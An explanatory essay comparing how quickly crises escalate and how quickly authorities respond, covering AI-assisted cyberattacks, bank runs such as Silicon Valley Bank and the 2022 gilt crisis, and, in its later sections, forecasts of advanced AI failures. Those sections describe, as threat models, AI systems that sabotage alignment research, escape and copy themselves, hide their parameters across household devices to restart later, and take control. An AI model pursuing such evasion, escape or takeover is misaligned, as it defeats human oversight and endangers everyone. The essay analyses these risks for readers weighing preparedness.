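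So far, attackers don't seem to have gained much from the extra flaws that people are finding with AI's help. Garrity traced 1,061 such flaws that had been published and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all flaws. The number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026, but the number newly known to be exploited grew by only 10 per cent. Garrity thinks the danger has been overhyped, though he concedes that attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is published, so these figures may rise.

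The security companies disagree about how much AI has sped up attacks. CrowdStrike links the shorter breakout times to AI and reports that attackers who use it increased their activity by 89 per cent in 2025, but that increase doesn't show how much AI shortened breakout times. Mandiant also saw attackers using AI, but it attributed the vast majority of successful break-ins that year to ordinary human and organisational failures. Neither company's data covers the models released in 2026.

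An attack from that summer better shows what automation can do. In August 2026, the maker of PaperCut, a program for managing printers, published a security warning. Four days later, an attacker began preparing to exploit the flaw, and less than four hours after that, he broke into his first victim. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that the security company GreyNoise eventually identified 395 affected organisations in 48 countries. The attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of those organisations.

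Defenders had more than four hours to respond, because they could start repairing the flaw as soon as the warning came out. An organisation that closed it within three days, as CISA requires for the riskiest flaws, would have been safe from this attacker, but one that took the typical 43 days would not. If the next attacker starts on the day of the warning, even three days will be too long, and organisations will have to disconnect vulnerable machines from the Internet until they can repair them.

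Defenders could use AI to keep up by finding flaws faster, but people still have to confirm each flaw, then write, test and install a patch. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but Garrity could match only 126 of them to published flaws. Some of the others may be false alarms, and developers may have fixed some without publishing them. The Center for Internet Security describes backlogs of reports so large that some programmes for handling them have closed, including one run by the makers of cURL, a tool built into much other software. If attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, these backlogs give them more time to attack.

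## Can authorities stop a financial panic in time?

Authorities can often stop a financial panic from spreading, even when they act too late to save the bank where it began. Silicon Valley Bank in California lost a quarter of its deposits in one day in March 2023 and failed the next morning. Two days later, the US government guaranteed all its deposits, and most other banks survived. The people who fought the Slammer worm had no comparable way to make infected machines stop attacking.

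### How a panic feeds itself

A bank promises to repay its depositors whenever they ask, but it puts most of their money into loans and bonds that take years to pay back. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $15 million in cash and $90 million in loans. It can repay everybody if they are patient. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, it might get only 80 per cent of their value, or $72 million. With the cash, that makes $87 million, so the last depositors in the queue lose $13 million between them. A depositor has no reason to withdraw early if she expects the others to wait, but she should try to withdraw before them if she expects them to rush. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in a 1983 model that either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

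How often runs ruin healthy banks is disputed. An article on the panic of 1907 from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that runs have seldom caused sound banks to fail and that people usually run on banks already in trouble. The two explanations are compatible, because bad news about losses can start a run and the fear of being last in the queue can then speed it up.

The point of no return comes when a bank can't make a payment it owes and can no longer borrow the money. How soon that happens depends on how fast depositors leave and how much cash the bank can raise. In 2008, supervisors feared that Citibank would lose 2 per cent of its deposits a day and noted that losing 7.2 per cent would exhaust its available cash, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), an essay by the economist Jonathan Rose.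 That would have taken about three and a half days at the feared rate, but less than two and a half hours if depositors had left as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the investors who fund them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Deposit insurance covered only about 6 per cent of its deposits, so most of its customers' money was at risk if it failed.

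Most of the dates below come from the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, including the chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, and from *Bank Oversight*, testimony by its vice chair for supervision (Barr, 2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Supervisors send the bank six findings about how it manages its cash, and call its assumptions about emergency funding unrealistic |
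| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors criticise its board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | The bank begins to fail its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since 2017 |
| 15 November 2022 | Supervisors tell the bank that its interest-rate models are unreliable |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve's governors on the bank's "significant safety and soundness risks" |
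| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and a plan to raise new capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers ask for about $42 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank expects customers to withdraw over $100 billion more; California closes it |
| 12 March 2023 | The government guarantees all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which has also failed |

Supervisors had found serious weaknesses 16 months before the run but acted slowly. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement and had not delivered it when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve judged its own approach "too deliberative". Staff wanted more evidence and a consensus before acting, and they hesitated to downgrade a bank that was still profitable and that their predecessors had rated satisfactory a few months earlier. New rules were also slow to take effect,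 and the bank's first official stress test was not due until 2024, more than two years after it had grown large enough to need one.

The bank's managers made matters worse. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that they ignored early signs of trouble and removed the contracts that protected the bank against rising interest rates. When a test showed that the bank would be about $18 billion short of cash over 30 days, they changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash it required by about $13 billion.

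Supervisors had criticised how the bank managed its risks but still thought it had enough cash. They also expected a run to be much slower than the one that came. The bank's test assumed that many depositors would wait until the second or third month of a crisis to leave. Supervisors doubted this, but moving those withdrawals into the first month added only $27 billion, even in the worst case calculated. On 9 March, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion within eight hours, according to California's banking regulator, DFPI (2023).

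Silicon Valley Bank's attempt to repair its finances set off the run. It sold bonds to raise cash, which turned a loss on paper into one that depositors could read about, and as Barr put it, they "did not like what they saw". A public warning about a bank likewise gives its depositors a reason to run, whereas a warning about an epidemic slows the disease by making people more careful. Supervisors kept their findings about the bank private until it had failed, Saphir (2023) reported for Reuters in *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors*. This avoided alarming depositors, but it also meant that nobody outside could press the bank to fix its problems early. In late 2021, before interest rates rose, it could have sold its bonds at a much smaller loss.

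Once the run on Silicon Valley Bank began, better detection could have gained only hours. Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*, found that tweets with the bank's stock symbol, which investors use, rose sharply at about nine in the morning on 9 March. Tweets with the bank's name followed about two and a half hours later. An official watching the investors' tweets would have known sooner, but the bank still couldn't have raised the money. It hadn't tested whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it couldn't quickly move its bonds there to secure a loan.

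By the end of the day the bank was $958 million short of cash, and it failed to make a payment to the Federal Reserve, according to the DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023). The order describes the bank as financially sound before 9 March, which is hard to reconcile with the weaknesses the Federal Reserve had recorded. The Federal Reserve's view was that better preparation for emergency borrowing would probably not have saved the bank but might have made its failure more orderly.

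### The British gilt crisis

In September 2022, by contrast, the Bank of England was poorly prepared for the danger in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds but responded within days. Pension schemes use these funds to hold gilts, or British government bonds. The funds borrow money to buy more gilts and pledge gilts as security for the loans.

Suppose such a fund has £100 million of its clients' money, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts. A 10 per cent fall in gilt prices would lose it £30 million, and a fall of one-third would lose it the whole £100 million. After the 10 per cent fall, it has £270 million of gilts and £70 million of clients' money. To get back to £3 of gilts for every £1 of clients' money, it must sell £60 million of gilts, more than a fifth of its holding. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and all of them have to sell again.

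On Friday 23 September, the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them. Investors demanded much higher returns on 30-year gilts, so prices fell. The move was about twice as large as during the rush for cash at the start of the pandemic, according to *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout ‘unprecedented’* (Dunton, 2022). The Independent reported that Bank of England officials worked on a plan through the night of 27 September. The Bank started buying gilts the next day, five days after Kwarteng's announcement.

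Lending to banks, a central bank's usual remedy, would not have worked well because the trouble was outside the banks. Deposits at British banks stayed relatively stable (Wilkins, 2024). Andrew Hauser, the Bank's executive director for markets, explained in a set of slides that loans to LDI funds would have left them even deeper in debt. He also said that pension funds weren't well placed to borrow quickly. The Bank bought gilts, which slowed the fall in prices and gave the LDI funds cash to repay their loans. Hauser later argued in the speech *Looking through a glass onion* (2023) that central banks need new tools for crises outside the banking system.

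The purchases ran for 13 working days, until 14 October (Hauser, 2022, *Thirteen days in October*). The first plan was too narrow. On 10 October, the Bank extended its purchases to index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation (Stapleton, *BoE responds to Treasury Committee on expanded emergency bond buying*).

It isn't certain how close the collapse was. The Bank told Parliament, in a letter quoted in FXStreet's *BOE letter to Treasury Committee*, that a large number of LDI funds would have owed more than they owned if it hadn't acted. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that several industry experts rejected talk of a widespread collapse of pension funds. The Bank's deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe, also admitted that it had never run stress tests on LDI funds. Even if the Bank overestimated the danger, acting was better than waiting to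 find out, because it could later sell the gilts it had bought.

The American authorities also acted within days of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In both countries, it was much easier for officials to agree on drastic measures during an emergency than it had been for the bank's supervisors to agree on modest ones beforehand.

### The slower crisis of 2007 and 2008

A slower crisis can still end badly. In August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds exposed to American mortgages. Depositors queued outside the British bank Northern Rock that September, and the American investment bank Bear Stearns almost failed in March 2008. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, thirteen months after BNP Paribas froze the funds.

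Central banks lent heavily during those months. This helped banks that were short of cash, but it didn't remove the losses on mortgages, and nobody could be sure which banks held those losses. Providing banks with new capital required decisions by governments and parliaments, which take longer than a central bank's loan. The US Congress rejected a $700 billion rescue fund on 29 September and approved it on 3 October. By then Lehman had already failed, and the recession had begun the previous December.

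### Have bank runs become faster?

Rose compared the most severe American bank runs since the Great Depression. The last column below shows the average share of deposits that customers withdrew per business day.

| Bank | Start of run | Insured share of deposits | Share withdrawn | Business days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
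| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Signature Bank | March 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 | 6 to 11% |

Silicon Valley Bank's run was about six times as fast as Continental's and 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual's. The comparison with Wachovia is less certain, because Wachovia's run lasted eight days according to the Federal Reserve's review but 19 calendar days according to Rose.

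Rose thinks that technology saved depositors only hours, or a day or two, in the 2023 runs, though many people blame smartphones for their speed. Large companies could already move money electronically in 1984. During Continental's run that year, the lobby stayed calm while staff in the electronic transfer room watched the orders come in, and some of them cried. Rose finds it more unusual that the depositors in 2023 had so much in common. Silicon Valley Bank's customers shared the same investors, who reportedly advised them to withdraw their money. Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million.

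If Rose is right, supervisors can identify the banks most exposed to a fast run by finding out who their depositors are. If technology is the main cause, supervisors should expect faster withdrawals everywhere. But the St. Louis Fed essay compares only seven runs, chosen because they were severe. The banks differed in their customers, technology and insurance all at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the speed of the runs.

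Research on social media uses more banks but measures speed less directly. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) ranked American regional banks by how much people had discussed them on Twitter before the run on Silicon Valley Bank. During the run, the most discussed third lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock-market value. Uninsured deposits and bond losses did not explain the difference. The more heavily discussed banks also had larger outflows of uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023. This is good evidence that talk on Twitter was linked to distress, but quarterly deposit figures can't show whether customers left within hours or weeks. Twitter users may also have paid more attention to banks whose customers were likely to run anyway.

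### Why a late response can still work

A central bank can create money at once by adding to a bank's account balance. On 12 March 2023, the Federal Reserve offered banks loans of up to a year against government bonds at their face value (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2023). A bond that would repay $100 in ten years but sell for only $85 now could secure a $100 loan. Banks that needed cash no longer had to sell such bonds at a loss, as Silicon Valley Bank had done.

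Guarantees can work even faster because they change what people expect. A depositor who believes that the government will repay her has no reason to run, whatever the other depositors do. In the earlier example, if all the depositors believe the guarantee, the bank can wait for its loans to be repaid and the government pays nothing. Fear of losing money has no incubation period, so officials don't face a wait like the nine days that followed Britain's first measure against COVID-19.

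Silicon Valley Bank closed on a Friday, which also gave officials a weekend to decide what to do while most depositors couldn't move their money. Automatic halts in share trading gain time in a similar way.

Finally, authorities can shift many financial losses from one group to another after the event. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their investments, but its depositors kept their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, estimated that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature would cost its fund $18.5 billion. About $15.8 billion of that was for protecting uninsured depositors, according to FDIC testimony republished by Compliance Alliance. Governments cannot transfer a death from COVID-19 in this way, or erase a thief's knowledge of stolen plans.

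These advantages have limits. The guarantee of 12 March formally covered only two failed banks. The next day, a Monday, First Republic's customers withdrew 23 per cent of its deposits, more than on the Friday before, and that bank failed on 1 May. Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023) quotes the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, telling senators that there "would have been a contagion" without the guarantee. He may well have been right, but he was defending his own decision, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. A central bank also can't create foreign currency, and its loans only postpone the failure of a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts. If a panic has already caused a recession, new money can't undo the years of unemployment that workers have already been through.

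### Do rescues cause the next panic?

The main objection to rescues is that people take more risks if they expect somebody else to bear the losses. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge told Congress that government support is key to preventing lasting harm from bank failures, but also worsens the basic problem of bankers' incentives (Judge (2023)). Depositors' incentives change too, because a company with $100 million in one bank has little reason to check that bank's health if it expects a guarantee. If the Cato Institute is right that runs mostly hit weak banks, guarantees also remove a threat that might have kept bankers careful.

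The American authorities let the shareholders lose their money and removed the senior managers, which preserved some of the penalty for failure. But Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders had always faced that risk, and its managers still took the gamble. Refusing to rescue uninsured depositors would have been a stronger warning to others, but it would also have made runs more likely at that moment. The objection is therefore a better argument for strict supervision in calm years than for letting a panic continue.

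The Bank of England tried to limit the problem by setting a deadline. On 11 October 2022, its governor, Andrew Bailey, told pension funds they had three days left to put their finances in order, and the government's borrowing costs immediately jumped, according to the New Statesman (2022). The Bank still stopped buying gilts on 14 October and had sold all of them by January 2023, according to its *Financial stability buy/sell tools*. If the funds had not been ready, the Bank would have had to choose between buying past its deadline and letting the panic resume.

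## How fast would failures of advanced AI escalate?

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI system from taking over a country, so researchers can only forecast how fast such a failure would escalate, and their forecasts range from seconds to decades. Whether a response would come in time depends on more than speed, because in several of these forecasts the harm becomes irreversible while life still looks normal, which can happen as easily in a slow failure as in a fast one.

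| Failure | What grows | Claimed speed | What people would see | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after AI speeds up its own development | AI's abilities, then its influence, then its factories | Months to decades; about a year in the best-known scenario | Rapid progress, and perhaps signs of sabotage inside one company | People rely on AI systems that they can neither check nor replace |
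| AI that copies itself | Copies, and the computers and money to run them | No agreed figure; depends on the supply of suitable computers | Thefts, odd network traffic, unexplained computing bills | Copies survive in more places than defenders can search |
| Attacks with AI's help | The number of capable attackers, then the worm or disease itself | Seconds to days per doubling once an attack spreads | The attack, but often not the preparation | Differs by attack |
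| Seizure of power with AI's help | One group's lead over everyone else | Months if AI research accelerates sharply | Contracts and appointments that look lawful | Opponents can no longer remove the group |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Dependence on AI | Years or decades | Good service and fewer skilled people | People can no longer manage without AI or agree to switch it off |

### When AI speeds up its own development

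AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the first of these failures in detail. One of its writers, Eli Lifland, explains it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the scenario, a leading AI company comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027. Its AI systems help build successors that are better at research, and those build better successors in turn. By December the company has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

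*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) derives this speed from two estimates. The first is how long people would need for each step without AI's help or any extra computing power for training. The second is how many times faster the work would go with AI.

| Step | Time for people alone (median) | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median date of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | From 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
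| From there to an AI vastly better than any human researcher | 19 years | From 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | From 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The second step, for example, would take about nine months at 25 times human speed and four weeks at 250 times. The forecast is about four months because the speed-up rises during the step. The three medians add up to 118 years of human research, which AI would complete in 13 months.

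Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast as the company's staff, but that research as a whole would go only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

The forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and even then it is very uncertain. Its 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. For the last step, the interval for people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland warned that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. It is a clear record of what two informed people believed, but a government can't use it to work out whether it would have one year or thirty.

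How fast failures would escalate depends largely on whether each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last. Better AI makes research more productive, but the easy ideas run out. Suppose that each doubling makes research 50 per cent more productive and makes the next doubling 30 per cent harder. Each doubling then takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before (1.3/1.5). If the first takes six months, any number of doublings would take less than four years in total, though a physical limit would eventually stop them. If each doubling instead makes research 30 per cent more productive and the next doubling 50 per cent harder, each takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and the tenth takes nearly 22 months.

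AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to estimate how fast AI progress could accelerate. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, progress can accelerate without more computing power. The results range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until the AI company gets more computing power. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's model, from the research organisation Forethought, relies mainly on how quickly AI has become more efficient at reaching the same performance. Neither kind of evidence comes from a period when AI did most of the research.

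Lifland's own estimates have become more cautious. In December 2025, he gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three. In the AXRP interview, he put the median gap between the two at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a loop in which AI improves only software from loops in which it also designs better chips or builds the factories that make them. Loops that involve hardware might start more gradually but could still become very fast. If a software explosion stalled, people would therefore have more time to respond, though perhaps not much.

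### A takeover that becomes visible too late

In the worse of AI 2027's two endings, AI systems that do not share their makers' goals kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. But Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027. In between, the economy booms, and the people technically in charge approve what the AI systems propose. The systems build robots and factories so that they can survive without people. A government that waited for deaths before responding would be more than two years late.

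Lifland says that he and his co-writers don't feel strongly about the length of this gap. They reason that an AI already in control loses little by waiting. He also thinks the chance that such an AI would kill all humans is below 50%. If he is right, the visible disaster might never come, even though people would have lost control in 2027.

Earlier in the story, the company gets a warning when staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research into alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company managers then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China has stolen an earlier model and is only a few months behind. In one ending they carry on, and in the other they slow down a little, switch to a safer design and survive, though they have too little time to be sure the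 design works.

Detection is therefore fast enough in AI 2027, and the outcome depends on the decision, much as it did in Britain in March 2020. In the scenario, though, the signs are visible by design. A real system might hide its sabotage better, or staff might see something ambiguous and argue about it for months. In the second case, those months would still count as detection time, even though the evidence was on their screens, as it was for the operators at Three Mile Island.

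### AI systems that copy themselves

Lifland thinks a rogue AI would usually do better to stay inside its company than to escape. The leading companies control most of the specialised chips it needs, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the systems still inside them. It would also risk discovery each time it spread. If it stayed, it could influence its successor's goals and wait for the company and the government to let it make their decisions. Escape becomes more attractive if the AI expects its makers to replace it and can't shape the replacement.

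If an AI did escape, its growth would depend on how fast it could get computers. Copying a file takes little time, but many machines can't run a large model. The Slammer worm, by contrast, could use every vulnerable machine it reached. If each copy of the AI earned enough from fraud to rent computers for another copy every ten days, one copy would become about 1,000 in 100 days. Defenders could stop the growth by finding and deleting 7 per cent of the copies each day. If they managed only 5 per cent, the number would still double every five or six weeks.

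A response that removes most copies of an AI can still fail if the remaining copies can start again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how an AI might split its trained parameters among thousands of household devices and leave behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that people have relaxed their defences, the program restarts the AI. The AI would run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first failure. Defenders would find it hard to know when they had removed it completely.

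Gruetzemacher thinks there may be a short period after an escape, which he calls the self-exfiltration window, when a capable AI still depends on a few identifiable computers. He contrasts this AI with a swarm of fairly unsophisticated self-copying agents, which are hard to eradicate because they are everywhere. The same response might take an hour against the AI during that window but be hopeless against the swarm.

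He sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic the response has to be. He also separates accidents from adversarial incidents, in which an AI is working against people.

| Class | Scale of the response | Examples for accidents | Examples for an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches; checkpoints where a person must approve | Closer monitoring; isolating the system |
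| 1 | Significant restrictions on vital infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks; denying the AI computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of vital infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and industry despite catastrophic damage |

Escalation can also lengthen the response time. An engineer can isolate one data centre on her own authority, but Gruetzemacher wants very reliable evidence and approval from the highest political level before a Class 2 shutdown, because it could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. The AI can keep spreading while leaders wait. He also expects a sudden jump from incidents that involve a single data centre to those that require much wider restrictions, because an AI that has left one building has probably reached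 many. Isolating a single data centre may then abruptly stop working, as contact tracing does once cases exceed the tracers' capacity.

### Attacks with AI's help

People can use AI to cause harm even if the AI itself doesn't go rogue. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they don't extend this to attackers. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. For example, a thief can try a new AI tool right away, without the years of testing a hospital might need. In their view, the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

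AI can shorten the preparation for an attack, which people seldom see, and speed up the attack itself. In cyberattacks it may do both, since software can find a flaw, break in and move to the next machine without waiting for a person. But defenders may still get a few days' warning, as they did before the PaperCut attack.

AI would mostly affect the preparation of a biological attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Each of these takes time and gives the authorities a chance to notice the attacker. After a release, the doubling time would depend on the germ and on how people behave. If cases doubled every three days, doctors would have the same amount of time to respond whether the virus was natural or had been released with AI's help. They would be worse off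 if AI had also helped the attacker make the virus spread faster or before symptoms appear.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. Defenders with early access to a new model therefore have a few months to fix what it can break.

### Seizing power with AI's help

A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, police officers and officials to obey him, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, he would need far fewer people. In this failure, one group's lead grows, and faster AI research could widen it greatly.

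Suppose one company is three months ahead of its only rival. If AI then makes its research ten times as fast, the company will make about 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before the rival gets the same help. The rival will be much further behind in ability, even though it is still only three months behind in time. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company for this kind of reason. An explosion that also required new chips and factories would spread power more widely, because many countries and industries would have to take part.

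These speeds are based on the assumptions that the leader keeps its methods secret and that ability turns into power quickly. Lifland suspects, but isn't certain, that advantages will compound, for example because the company with the best AI can afford to buy its rivals' chips. A theft like the one in AI 2027 would shrink the lead within days.

Outsiders might see only a government signing contracts with a successful company. Each step can weaken the people who would have to respond to the next one, as with the politician who replaces his judges. The point of no return may come without any visible crisis, when the last institution able to remove the group starts to depend on the group's AI.

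### Losing influence gradually

The slowest failure is a gradual loss of human influence, which requires neither malice nor a sudden jump in AI capability. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A company or government may still gain by handing tasks to AI, and may lose to competitors if it refuses.

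Gruetzemacher expects "slow capture" to take years, as people come to rely on AI in one sector after another, lose the skills to do the work themselves and stop overseeing it properly. Suppose a country hands its tax collection to AI. In the first year, the former officials could return within weeks. After fifteen years, many have retired, nobody has trained their successors, and the old procedures no longer fit the law. Going back might now take five years, but because nothing has gone wrong, nobody has had a reason to measure how much the response time has grown.

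In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a less even path, which she calls accumulative risk. Many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks, weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. The collapse may be quick, but the escalation begins years earlier with harms that people treat as separate problems. A government that timed only the collapse would badly underestimate how much time there had been to respond.

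Slow growth will sometimes help responders catch up with a harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that handing tasks to AI isn't in itself a loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. But a slow harm can also go unnoticed for years, as HIV did. A gradual loss of influence to AI could be hard to notice because its early symptoms are lower costs and better service.

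The pressure to hand over decisions could become very strong if AI's judgement were better. In December 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi complained in *AI #197* that many people reject a handover without having an alternative: "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." A process that Gruetzemacher expects to take years might take months with a superintelligence, as it does in *AI 2027*.

### Do institutions limit the speed?

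Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions will slow most of this escalation. They argue that AI affects the world mainly when people deploy it, and that people deploy it slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After failures like this, doctors and regulators want more testing. An AI learned to play chess from experience within hours, but a similar process took more than two decades for self-driving cars because nobody could let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads.

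Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI research can accelerate without limit, because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and publishing more papers can make it harder for a new idea to get attention. They expect automation to play a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that the hospitals in these examples are among the most cautious. While hospitals were still evaluating their official tools, 76 per cent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The essay predicts that AI laboratories, governments and armed forces will matter most and will adopt AI early. It also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades self-driving cars have taken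 may only show how inefficiently today's AI learns.

The essay agrees that there will be no sudden jump, and its own model contains none, but it points out that a continuous curve can still be very steep. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that gradual progress is slow. If research smoothly becomes ten times as fast, an institution that expected ten years to adjust will have closer to one.

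The point about teenagers is weaker, because even if a car learned to drive in twenty hours, its maker would still have to convince regulators that it was safe, which could take years of trials. Doctors' use of ChatGPT is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a doctor who asks it for a second opinion still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

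The two sides are partly describing different failures. Hospital rules and road trials would slow a gradual loss of influence and might slow the building of robot factories. They would do little to slow research inside an AI company, where the staff can use a new model the day they finish it, and nothing to slow a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect fast attacks, which is consistent with their account of the economy. The two sides mainly disagree about whether faster research inside a few companies would soon give AI enough power to get around the slower institutions outside.

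### How fast is AI improving now?

METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which means 17-fold growth in a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for horizons based on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, or about sevenfold growth in a year. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it has become harder to tell whether the trend is continuing.

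AI companies also report how much of their research is done by AI. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic's are based on ratings made by its own models.

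The share of a project's work that AI does differs from how much it speeds the project up. If AI takes over 26 per cent of the working time and does that part instantly, but the remaining steps still have to follow one another at the old pace, the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to take over half of the working time. In practice, AI also helps with the other steps and runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, so the actual speedup could be higher. In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration.

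The picture may have changed since then. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic had warned in a filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk in such a filing, so this is weaker evidence than a measurement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on an assessment that METR published that month after three months inside Anthropic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cites it as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress dramatically. He used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

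Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, though less far. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's next update brought its forecasts forward only slightly. The futurist Ramez Naam remains sceptical that AI's self-improvement will cause an intelligence explosion (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, said that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

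### From capability to harm

Harm can grow faster or slower than the abilities of the system causing it, so even a perfectly measured doubling time for AI's abilities would not be a doubling time for harm. The Slammer worm's abilities never improved, but its infections doubled within seconds. In early 2026, AI was helping people find more software flaws, but the number known to be exploited grew far more slowly than the number published.

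For attacks, a simple equation connects the two:

harm per month = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

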